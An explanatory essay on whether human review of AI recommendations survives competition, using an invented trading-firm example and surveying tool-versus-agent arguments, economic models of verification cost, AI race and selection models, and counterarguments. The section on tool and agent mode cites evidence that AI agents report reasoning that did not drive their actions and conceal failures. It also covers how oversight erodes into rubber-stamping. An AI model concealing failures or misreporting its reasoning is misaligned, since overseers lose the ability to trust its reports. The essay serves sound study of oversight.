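# Human oversight of AI decisions when competitors do not wait

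## What it means to review an AI recommendation before acting

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. In one form, pre-action review, a person examines what the AI recommends and approves, changes or rejects it before anything happens. A doctor does this when she reads a program's suggested diagnosis before making her own, as does a programmer who reads AI-written code before releasing it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, found that nearly all of them agreed human approval is the current default. Many also expected it to give way to looser supervision as confidence in the systems grows.

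Review takes time and costs wages, and a competitor may decide to do without it. Suppose a trading firm holds two million shares of a manufacturer at $50 each, worth $100 million in total. At ten in the morning, the firm's AI recommends selling them all because it predicts the price will fall by 4 per cent before the market closes. The firm's rules require an analyst to approve any sale of this size, and she needs ten minutes. A rival also owns shares in the manufacturer and runs a similar AI, which sells without human approval.

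If the recommendation is right, the rival gets the better price. Should the price slip by 1 per cent while the analyst reads, her check has cost the firm about $1 million. But the recommendation may rest on a mistake, say a news item about another company with a similar name. Then the analyst has a chance to save a good holding, and nobody at the rival firm is in a position to do the same. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

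### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

The analyst in this example is a human in the loop because nothing happens until she approves. If the firm let its AI sell by itself while she watched a screen with a stop button, she would be a human on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without the person. They compare the second to a switch, because the process produces a decision by default and the person can only prevent, change or override it.

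If the analyst is away from her desk, the firm keeps its shares under a gate but sells them under a switch. The two can look alike on her screen. An older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, puts them on neighbouring levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this as one more increment when the person's role has changed in kind. For the trading firm, the change could be as small as replacing "sell if she approves" with "sell in thirty seconds unless she objects". On a busy morning, the old rule delays sales, while the new one lets them go through without anyone examining them.

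Review after the fact is weaker still, at least for the decision under review. People read logs or audit a sample of decisions at intervals, and what they learn can change the system's later behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study in which tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI and gave feedback on the AI's answers. A trading firm might have a committee read the week's trades every Friday. The committee can adjust the model, but it cannot reverse the trades. If the firm instead held all its orders until the committee had met, the committee would be reviewing before action, because it could intervene before the decisions took effect, however long that took. Firms can also set limits before the system runs, such as pre-trade controls, which automatically check the price or size of an order.

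Sources define "over the loop" differently. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats it as another name for "on the loop" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), and adds "out of the loop" for systems that no person can override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" only for people who set objectives and look at overall results.

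Saying that a human is in the loop also means little without specifying which decision the human oversees. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Similarly, the trading firm's analyst approves the sale, but a program then splits the two million shares into thousands of small orders that she can at most watch.

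The law draws on both positions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These provisions mostly let a person intervene, but the article is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Singapore's newer framework for AI agents takes a middle course. It asks firms to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, FutureCIO reports in *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

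None of these terms describes how good the review is. A compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if she approves everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest form, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to review.

### Tool mode and agent mode

Another way to draw the same line is to ask what the program does once it has found its best option. Holden Karnofsky drew it this way in 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend that charity, which worked on the dangers of highly capable AI. One of his objections was that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

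Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change settings to see another, or ignore the recommendation. Karnofsky described such a program as following two instructions. The first is to calculate which action would do most to maximise some quantity, given the available data. The second is to summarise the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that also score well. An agent follows the same first instruction, but its second is to execute the action. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the second, and that most modern software allows this.

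In the trading example, both firms' AIs use prices and news to calculate which orders would maximize some quantity, such as the portfolio's value at the end of the day. One firm's AI runs in tool mode and prints the result for the analyst, while the rival's runs in agent mode and sends the orders itself.

Karnofsky thought tool mode "far more safe" for machines much more intelligent than people. He reasoned that a program that scores options and displays them has no instruction to bring about any outcome, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the person reading the display. People can also look into the program's reasoning and predictions, and test a plan, before anyone acts on it. A later post, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the point with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one of which is to kill everybody, and a person who sees that plan on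 a list can reject it.

The two parts do not apply equally well to ordinary business. The argument from motive fits a route planner, but it fits current AI agents less well, because they run on language models and carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that such agents sometimes report reasoning that did not drive their actions, or conceal failures in their reports. The argument from visibility does not depend on motive, but it works only if the reader can recognise a bad plan. A plan that involves killing everybody is easy to recognise as bad. "Sell two million shares" looks equally sensible whether the prediction behind it is right or wrong, so the analyst has to check the prediction as well as the recommendation.

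Karnofsky later relied less on the distinction. He had thought it was a likely reason why experts were unconcerned about the risks of advanced AI, but in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he wrote that he no longer believed they had strong reasons for being unconcerned. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that competition would favour agents anyway. The step from answering to acting is short. A systems administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described taking it routinely, by first writing a script that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

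### Reasons, code and simulation

What can the analyst do with her ten minutes? She can ask for the reasons, read the code, or simulate the result.

The most familiar way to review a recommendation is to ask for the reasons behind it. The PDPC holds that a person in the loop needs enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors the AI used, their values and their weights. A language model can also supply its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. In the example, the AI might cite a report that the manufacturer has lost its largest customer. The analyst may know that the report is two years old, or that it concerns the company with the similar name. She may also notice an omission, such as a promise to a client not to sell before the end of the quarter. This method is good at exposing factual errors and omissions, but it works only to the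 extent that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.

Code inspection covers both the code that produced the recommendation and the code that would carry it out. In the first, the analyst, or more likely a programmer working with her, might find that the program read a price in pence as a price in pounds, or matched news to companies by the first word of their names. If the prediction comes from a neural network, they can read only the code around it, because the network itself is a mass of numbers. In the second, they might find that a program that places orders has no lowest acceptable price, or that it resends an order whenever the confirmation is late and so sells the same shares twice. An explanation of why the shares will fall would not reveal such faults. Reading code is laborious, though, and people look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research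 in which experienced developers took an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are short automatic checks on single pieces of a program.

The analyst can use simulation to estimate what would happen if the firm followed the recommendation, without examining the model's reasons or code. A backtest, which runs a trading strategy on past data, would show her whether selling on signals like this one has usually been profitable. She could also simulate the sale itself. Suppose the model shows that selling everything at once would push the average price down to $47.50. The firm would give up $5 million to avoid a predicted loss of $4 million, so it would do better to keep the shares. Spread over the day, the same sale might fetch $49.50 a share and cost only $1 million. In that case, the recommendation to sell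 was sound, but selling everything at once would be a mistake. However, a simulation depends on its model of the market, and this one may leave out the rival who is selling the same shares that morning. AI agents in general are hard to test fully because developers build them to work in situations that nobody has listed in advance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot cover every possible failure.

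### Competing to be first, to produce most, or to decide best

How much the ten minutes matter depends on what the two firms are competing for.

Sometimes competitors race to act first. The manufacturer's price will fall once, and whoever sells before the fall gains at the expense of whoever sells after it. Review then adds to the firm's latency, the time between information arriving and the firm acting on it. Spending more does not easily reduce this delay, since two analysts who each read the whole recommendation take as long as one. The fastest markets leave no time for human review at all, and the PDPC gives high-speed financial trading as a case where a human in the loop would be unfeasible.

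Other firms compete on volume. Grab, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore, told the PDPC that it had to match drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each match, Grab would need over 800 reviewers working at any moment. The main cost of review here is labour, since each reviewer adds to the price of the ride, but having too few delays the matches. Grab kept people out of the loop partly for this reason and partly because a poor match seldom endangers anyone. Software firms face a similar problem when AI agents write code faster than their programmers can read it.

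Other firms compete on the quality of their decisions. Suade Labs, another company in the PDPC's framework, sells software that helps financial institutions comply with regulation. The company keeps a person in the loop because interpreting the results takes legal knowledge and a wrong answer is expensive for the customer. An extra hour matters little in such work, and careful review may be part of what the customer pays for. But the reviewer may make the decision worse. Gwern claims that this happened in advanced chess, where people play with computer assistance, and that from about 2007 the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games.

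The trading firm can face any of these contests. If the AI reacts to this morning's news, the firm is in a race. If the AI produces recommendations on three thousand holdings every day, the firm is short of analysts to review them. If it predicts that the manufacturer's products will be obsolete in five years, the analyst can take a week to answer without giving the rival much of an advantage.

### Where the views part

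People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether the firm should keep its analyst. The answer depends largely on whether she catches errors. If she approves nearly everything, including the mistaken sale, her review delays the firm without any benefit. If she does catch errors, her review still loses seconds where the firm competes on speed and adds salaries where it competes on volume, and people disagree about whether these burdens are enough to drive careful firms out of business.

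People also disagree about who bears the loss when a firm skips the check. A rival that sells by mistake loses its own money, which gives it a reason to be careful. But its sale may also lower the price for everyone else who owns the shares. Economists would call this an external cost because it falls on people who didn't make the decision, and a firm has much less reason to spend money preventing it. A final question is whether the firm could reorganise its review so that the analyst sees only the few recommendations that need her, or whether changing the present arrangement would take a rule that makes the rival wait as well.

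## The case that competition removes the human reviewer

People who expect competition to remove the reviewer may still think review is useful. They argue that a firm whose rivals act immediately will either drop the check or fall behind, even if every manager would prefer a market in which everyone checked. Gwern Branwen made the core economic argument for this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Other authors have explained why checking might stay expensive while AI gets cheaper, and have modelled how rivals push each other into taking less care.

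### The person as the slowest step

Gwern starts from what customers want. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit. People accept advice as long as machines cannot deliver the result. Once one seller delivers it, a seller who offers only advice has a worse product. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an advocacy page from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI laboratories are interested in agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

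The disadvantage also grows as AI improves. Here Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one step of it gets faster. Let a decision take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time spent on the step they want to improve. If they make the step k times faster, the decision takes (1 − p) + p/k, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

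1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

However large k becomes, p/k cannot fall below zero, so the factor can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose the AI takes 1 second to make a recommendation and a person takes 9 seconds to check it. The AI's share of the ten seconds is 0.1. If engineers make the AI instant, the decision still takes 9 seconds, and the process is only 10/9, or 1.11, times faster. If the firm removes the person instead, the decision takes 1 second and the process is 10 times faster. (Gwern puts the most a firm can gain by perfecting a 10 per cent step at 10 per cent. That is the saving in time, while the gain in decisions per hour is 11 per cent.)

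If the AI improves until it needs only a tenth of a second, a decision takes 9.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 seconds without her, so removing her makes the system 91 times faster. Every advance that leaves her pace unchanged therefore increases the benefit of removing her. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually do better with an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay, no improvement to the program could make the system more than twice as fast. He thinks no firm in that business can be profitable with many people in its loops, so the runaway losses at the trading firm Knight Capital did not surprise him.

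The same arithmetic applies to cost. If the AI's work costs 10 cents per decision and the reviewer's costs 90, making the AI free would cut the total from a dollar to 90 cents, while removing the reviewer would cut it to 10 cents. This saving matters more than speed to a firm that competes on volume.

Amdahl's law holds wherever one step has to wait for another, but it measures only time, not what that time is worth. If the trading firm's AI needs one second and its analyst ten minutes, removing the analyst makes the sale 601 times faster. That speed is worth about $1 million if the price falls by 1 per cent during those ten minutes, and nothing if the price doesn't change.

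### Whether the reviewer still contributes

A slow reviewer may still be worth keeping if she catches serious mistakes. Gwern argues that she catches fewer as the AI improves. Her judgement also gets less practice, as happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation, and eventually she spoils more decisions than she rescues. His examples include advanced chess and aviation. In aviation, he writes, human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. The accident figures are weak evidence for this because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

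In Gwern's example of American military drones, the Air Force used drones so heavily that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them. He saw signs that operational pressure was turning those pilots into rubber stamps, although the military had insisted that it would always keep a person in the loop. By 2019, he adds, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. An organisation can thus lose effective review without deciding to abolish it, because the work grows faster than the staff.

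Gwern argues that the pressure to adopt agents "will always be there", and that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He does not claim that every reviewer will disappear, and he accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances, and fear of rare but very large losses or of many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption.

His second argument is that acting makes a system more capable. An AI that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It surpassed professional players only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that the records did not contain. This argument gives less reason to remove the reviewer than the economic one does. AlphaGo practised in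 games where a bad move harmed nobody. A trading firm could likewise let its AI practise in simulation and learn from the results of approved trades, while the analyst still approved every live order. She would slow its learning mainly by rejecting unusual trades whose results would have taught it something.

### Why checking might stay expensive

Gwern's economic argument assumes that the AI keeps improving while the reviewer does not. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around that difference. For every task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of having a person verify that the output is right.

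The simplest version of the model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 for the easiest to i = 1 for the hardest. Automating a task costs i/K, where K is computing power and the knowledge that machines can draw on. Verifying it costs w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, S is her accumulated experience, and t is the "feedback latency", the time before anyone can know whether the output was right. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it, which does not depend on K.

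Feedback latency ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler finds in a program to years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because the person who approved the output remains answerable for any undiscovered mistake. At the trading firm, a prediction about this afternoon's price leaves the analyst little time to think, but she will know by the close whether it was right. If the AI predicts that the manufacturer's products will be obsolete in five years, she has a week to study the question, but nothing she reads in that week can settle it. Even in a market that gives reviewers plenty of time, they may therefore be unable to tell good recommendations from bad.

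Expert reviewers can work faster because they can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but they also earn higher wages. If wages rise with experience faster than review time falls, hiring a better reviewer makes each check cost more.

In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, and verifies the output when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. Trouble comes from tasks that pass only the first test, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose the wage is 1 and people can affordably check only the easiest 40 per cent of tasks. With K at 0.5, machines are cheaper than workers on the easiest half of tasks, so a tenth of all tasks can go to machines without an affordable check. If K doubles to 1, machines are cheaper on virtually everything, and that share rises to 60 per cent. The reviewers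 are exactly as good as they were before. (These numbers are invented to show how the formulas work.)

A careful firm could leave those tasks to people. Catalini and colleagues argue that it often will not, because it counts only the losses that it has to pay for. In their account, the firm sets its verification budget to minimise

spending on checks + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

L is the amount of work the firm's AI agents do, s is the share of it that people verify, and 1 − τ measures how far the agents' work departs from what people wanted. The harm from unverified work is L × (1 − s) × (1 − τ), and ℓ is the price the firm itself pays for each unit of that harm. If ℓ is zero, the firm does best to spend as little on checks as it can. Suppose a check costs $400 and prevents an expected loss of $1,000. A firm that would bear the whole loss buys the check, but one that would bear only $300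 of it saves $100 by going without, even though this leaves everyone together $600 worse off. Catalini and colleagues describe deploying agents without such checks as "privately rational".

In the model, checking can also become more expensive over time. Reviewers gain experience by doing the work themselves, so a firm that automates junior jobs stops training its future reviewers. In the simplest version, experience settles at the yearly amount of practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If machines take over half the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and the cost of checking doubles at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence about junior jobs, but it does not show that the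 remaining workers have become worse at checking. Experienced reviewers also contribute to their own replacement, because the next system can learn from each correction they make.

The model's most disputable assumption is that computing power (K) does not affect the cost of verifying. If a firm used a second AI as the checker, more computing power would make checking cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, but they warn that two systems trained on similar data will share blind spots, so the second will approve the first one's mistakes. They assume this penalty is large but do not measure it. They also accept that better monitoring tools could shorten feedback latency, which would let people check more. They describe their account of how firms choose a verification budget as a sketch that still needs full formal treatment. The model therefore explains how cheap automation and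 expensive checking could lead to unreviewed decisions, but it does not establish how expensive checking will be.

### Two firms and one temptation

In that model, each firm weighs its own costs. A rival makes the choice harder because a firm's earnings from careful work depend on whether its competitor is careful too. A small game illustrates this dependence.

Two firms each decide whether to review their AI's recommendations. If both do, each earns 5. If only one skips review, it acts sooner, takes business from the other and earns 7, while the careful firm earns 2. If both skip, neither gets ahead, both make more mistakes, and each earns 3. In the table, the first number in each pair is the firm's profit and the second is its rival's.

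| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Firm skips | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the rival reviews, the firm earns 7 by skipping review and 5 by reviewing. If the rival skips, the firm earns 3 by skipping and 2 by reviewing. Skipping therefore pays more whatever the rival does, which makes it the dominant strategy. The rival reasons in the same way, so both skip and earn 3, although both would have earned 5 if they had reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how competition could remove a check that every firm in the market values, even if their managers foresee and regret the result.

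Now suppose that any firm that skips review must bear an expected loss of 3 from its own mistakes, which is subtracted from its profit in the table. If the rival reviews, skipping earns 7 − 3 = 4, and reviewing earns 5. If the rival skips, skipping earns 3 − 3 = 0, and reviewing earns 2. Reviewing now earns more whatever the rival does, so both firms keep their reviewers without any agreement or law that requires it.

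Skipping still dominates if the firm bears a loss of less than 1, and reviewing dominates if it bears more than 2. In between, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one reviews and the other skips. With a loss of 1.5, for instance, a firm earns 5.5 by skipping and 5 by reviewing if its rival reviews, but 1.5 by skipping and 2 by reviewing if its rival skips. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the loss falls on the firm that caused it. If skipping causes an expected loss of 3 but nine-tenths of it falls on outsiders, the firm bears only 0.3, and skipping dominates again.

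Even in the original game, the careful firm earns 2 when its rival skips review. If that is enough to pay its staff and lenders, it can keep reviewing as long as its owners accept the lower profit. To show that reviewers disappear even from firms whose owners want to keep them, the argument must also include the premise that firms that fall behind go out of business, or that careful firms gradually shrink relative to careless ones.

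### When second place is worth nothing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which falling behind is fatal or close to it. The paper is about teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but it offers its model for any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. The model treats precautions as a matter of degree, so a team can cut them slightly instead of abandoning them.

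Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

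Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and on those occasions the cut adds ε to the chance of a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain, se/µ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(en),

or full safety where the formula gives more than 1.

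When µ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, each of two teams chooses full safety, while each of five chooses 0.4. Information can also increase the danger. When two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A larger field then makes it more likely that a strong team wins without cutting corners.

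This race strengthens the case against the reviewer in one respect. At an enmity of 1, a team cuts its precautions even though causing a disaster would leave it with 0, because losing the race would also leave it with 0. In the two-firm game, a loss of 3 was enough to restore review because the careful firm could still earn 2 by coming second. A firm that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has little reason to fear a mistake that would also bankrupt it. How far this applies to ordinary business depends on whether a firm that comes second can still make money. It can't in a race for a single prize, but several trading firms can make money on the same shares on the same day.

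### Selection without a decision

Competition might also remove reviewers gradually, without any firm deciding that review is a mistake. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI systems. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

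Dan Hendrycks's paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" describes a hypothetical scenario in which people at first check AI output carefully. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the oversight to save money. They give the systems vaguer goals, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose out to their competitors. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems under weaker constraints because they have more options. An AI told never to break the law must pass up opportunities open to one told not to get caught. Mandatory human approval is a similar constraint, since it rules out any action that must be taken before a person can finish reviewing it.

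The firm in the scenario makes a plausible error when it treats a long run without corrections as proof that the reviewer is unnecessary. Such a run proves little if mistakes are rare. Suppose the trading firm receives one large recommendation on each of 250 trading days a year, and one in a thousand is badly wrong. The chance of a whole year without a bad one is about 78 per cent, and some firms that had such a year would cut the reviewer because of it.

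Selection can make human review rare through ordinary growth, even if no firm that reviews AI decisions stops doing so. Suppose two firms start at equal size, and the one that reviews grows by 5 per cent a year while the one that skips review grows by 10 per cent. The firm that reviews has 28 per cent of their combined business after twenty years and 9 per cent after fifty. But if one unreviewed mistake wipes out 70 per cent of the faster-growing firm in the twentieth year, the firm that reviews is then the larger of the two. Selection therefore removes the reviewer only if skipping review leaves firms better off over a period long enough to include the rare disasters.

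*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, extends the argument to how well people can understand AI systems. Some AIs help people build new ones that are more capable but harder to interpret. If firms adopt those systems because they perform better, the remaining reviewers understand less of what they are checking and catch fewer mistakes. Competition could therefore make review less useful, which would then give firms a good reason to abandon it.

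### The premises that need evidence

None of these models can establish by itself that competition will remove human reviewers, because each model's conclusion depends on the values assumed for certain quantities.

The first premise is that delay reduces a firm's profits. The profits of 7 and 2 in the two-firm game depend on the faster firm taking a lot of business from the slower one. In a market where customers barely notice an extra hour, both profits would be much closer to 5.

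The view also holds only if review adds little compared with the cost of the delay. Suppose each check costs the trading firm $1 million in worse prices, and a mistaken sale would cost it $5 million. The analyst's review is worth the delay only if she stops a mistaken sale in at least one recommendation out of five. If the delay costs $10,000, one in five hundred is enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether people catch errors at anything like these rates, and the results may differ depending on whether they review explanations, code or simulations.

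Finally, the firm that skips review must escape most of the resulting loss. The harm may fall on outsiders, it may appear only after the managers have collected their bonuses, or the firm may go bankrupt before it pays. If the firm bears the full loss and can survive coming second, it may keep the reviewer out of self-interest.

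## The case that human oversight can survive competition

Some writers think most firms suffer enough of the harm from their own mistakes to keep checking the decisions that matter, so careful firms should end up ahead of careless ones. Others accept that people will stop approving each decision, but argue that people can still oversee AI by setting limits on its decisions.

### Oversight that pays for itself

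Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the commercial argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people in control of it. They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They accept that firms will always be tempted to hand whole jobs over to AI. But a firm that does so can no longer see what its system is doing, and they expect the added risk to deter it. In the two-firm game, they are predicting that a firm that skips review usually loses more from its own mistakes than it gains from its rival.

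Narayanan and Kapoor's first piece of evidence is that firms and public bodies adopt new methods slowly when the stakes are high. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical models that were decades old, although far more powerful methods existed. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. For example, Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so it could score well in tests partly by flagging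 patients whom doctors were already treating. Hospitals discovered the fault by using the tool, so caution did not prevent this mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt Gwern's claim that an AI learns faster if it is free to act. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered games in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar cycle, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that cycle took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. A trading firm's AI would face a similar limit if it could learn only from live trades, because its mistakes would lose money.

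They also doubt that speed matters as much as Gwern's arithmetic implies. They think few tasks outside games need very fast reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in control of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety affecting competition is self-driving cars. Waymo released its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, and Uber had to sell its unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much that will hurt it. They believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes, but four companies are a small sample. Because it was a regulator that took away Cruise's licence, it is also unclear how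 much of the effect came from the market and how much from the law. The example gives little evidence about pre-action review, because Waymo was cautious about where and how quickly it put its cars on the road, but the cars steer and brake without anyone's approval.

The essay relies on regulation as well as the market. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as they did in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Those companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger beforehand. This kind of competition ended once regulation made the companies pay. In social media, however, TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds chosen by algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. A crash is easy to trace to a car and damages the manufacturer's reputation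 at once, whereas researchers still dispute which harms social media causes. The commercial argument is therefore strongest where people can quickly see a failure and tell who caused it.

Financial regulators hope that customers will reward careful firms. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, expects trust in how a firm's AI behaves to become "a meaningful differentiator". This expectation is partly an aim, since the AFM also writes that trustworthy AI "should become the competitive standard".

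Some survey evidence links better controls on AI agents to better results. For *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), the consultancy EY, with Oxford Economics, questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Only 6 per cent said they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of this group, 64 per cent named savings of time or cost among the agents' most valuable results, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation. Well-managed organisations may be better at both controlling agents and saving money.

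The same 6 per cent were also more willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval (54 per cent were, compared with 33 per cent of the rest). If oversight brought these organisations a net benefit, it did so by reducing the need to review actions in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor call human approval of every action an extreme form of oversight. In most settings, they write, it removes so much of the benefit of automation that the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They therefore largely agree with Gwern about the analyst who reads every recommendation. They expect audits, monitoring and automatic stops to survive instead, and predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

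### Separating prediction from action

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered Gwern on different grounds. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not claim that a person must always be in the loop. He focused instead on where an AI's ability comes from, arguing that developers get the most from their computing power by training a very large model to predict fixed data, then adding a much smaller component that turns the predictions into something useful. He said that 99.9 per cent of the computation for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, went into learning to predict text, and that a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot.

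If Barak is right, a firm can use the most capable predictor available without letting it act, and its rival's agent will be no better at forecasting. That weakens Gwern's argument that acting makes an AI more capable. His economic argument is unaffected, because the rival still sells ten minutes earlier. Separating prediction from action lets the analyst decide whether to act on a forecast, but the firm can give that decision to another program. GPT-3.5 also dates from 2022, and developers have since put much more computation into training models to reason and act, so prediction's share of training is probably smaller now.

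### From approving decisions to setting limits

People who want humans to oversee AI by setting limits rather than reviewing each decision can point to how firms already treat their employees. A bank tells an experienced trader how much she may risk and watches her results without approving each trade. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that delegation itself is old, and so is the risk that the delegate will pursue the wrong ends. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he asked for no new regulations, but stressed governance, transparency and accountability.

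Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trading firm lets its AI sell up to 100,000 of its two million shares alone and requires the analyst's approval for the rest. If selling the whole holding by mistake would cost $5 million, the limit keeps the loss to $250,000 before she reviews anything. But if the recommendation is right and a ten-minute wait for the whole holding would cost $1 million, selling the first 100,000 shares at once saves only $50,000 of that. With a limit of one million shares, the firm would save $500,000 on a good recommendation and lose $2.5 million on a bad one. A limit lets the firm choose how much error to accept in return for speed, but it doesn't catch mistakes that fall within it.

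*AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), describes how firms in wholesale markets combine AI with this kind of oversight. FMSB is a private industry body and based its observations on discussions with its own members. Firms most often use AI as one part of a larger automated system. The AI might forecast a price, or estimate how easily the firm could sell a share, and pass the result to a conventional program that places the orders. Some firms also use AI to choose where to send an order or how to split it. FMSB knows of no generative AI in direct trading applications. It reports that none of the systems is fully autonomous, and that all remain under human supervision and subject to controls that do not depend on AI, such as limits on order size.

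FMSB also notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Their staff are therefore on the loop, and "human supervision" here does not mean that a person approves each trade. The systems resemble Barak's division of labour in that one program predicts and another acts, but the acting program does not wait for a person.

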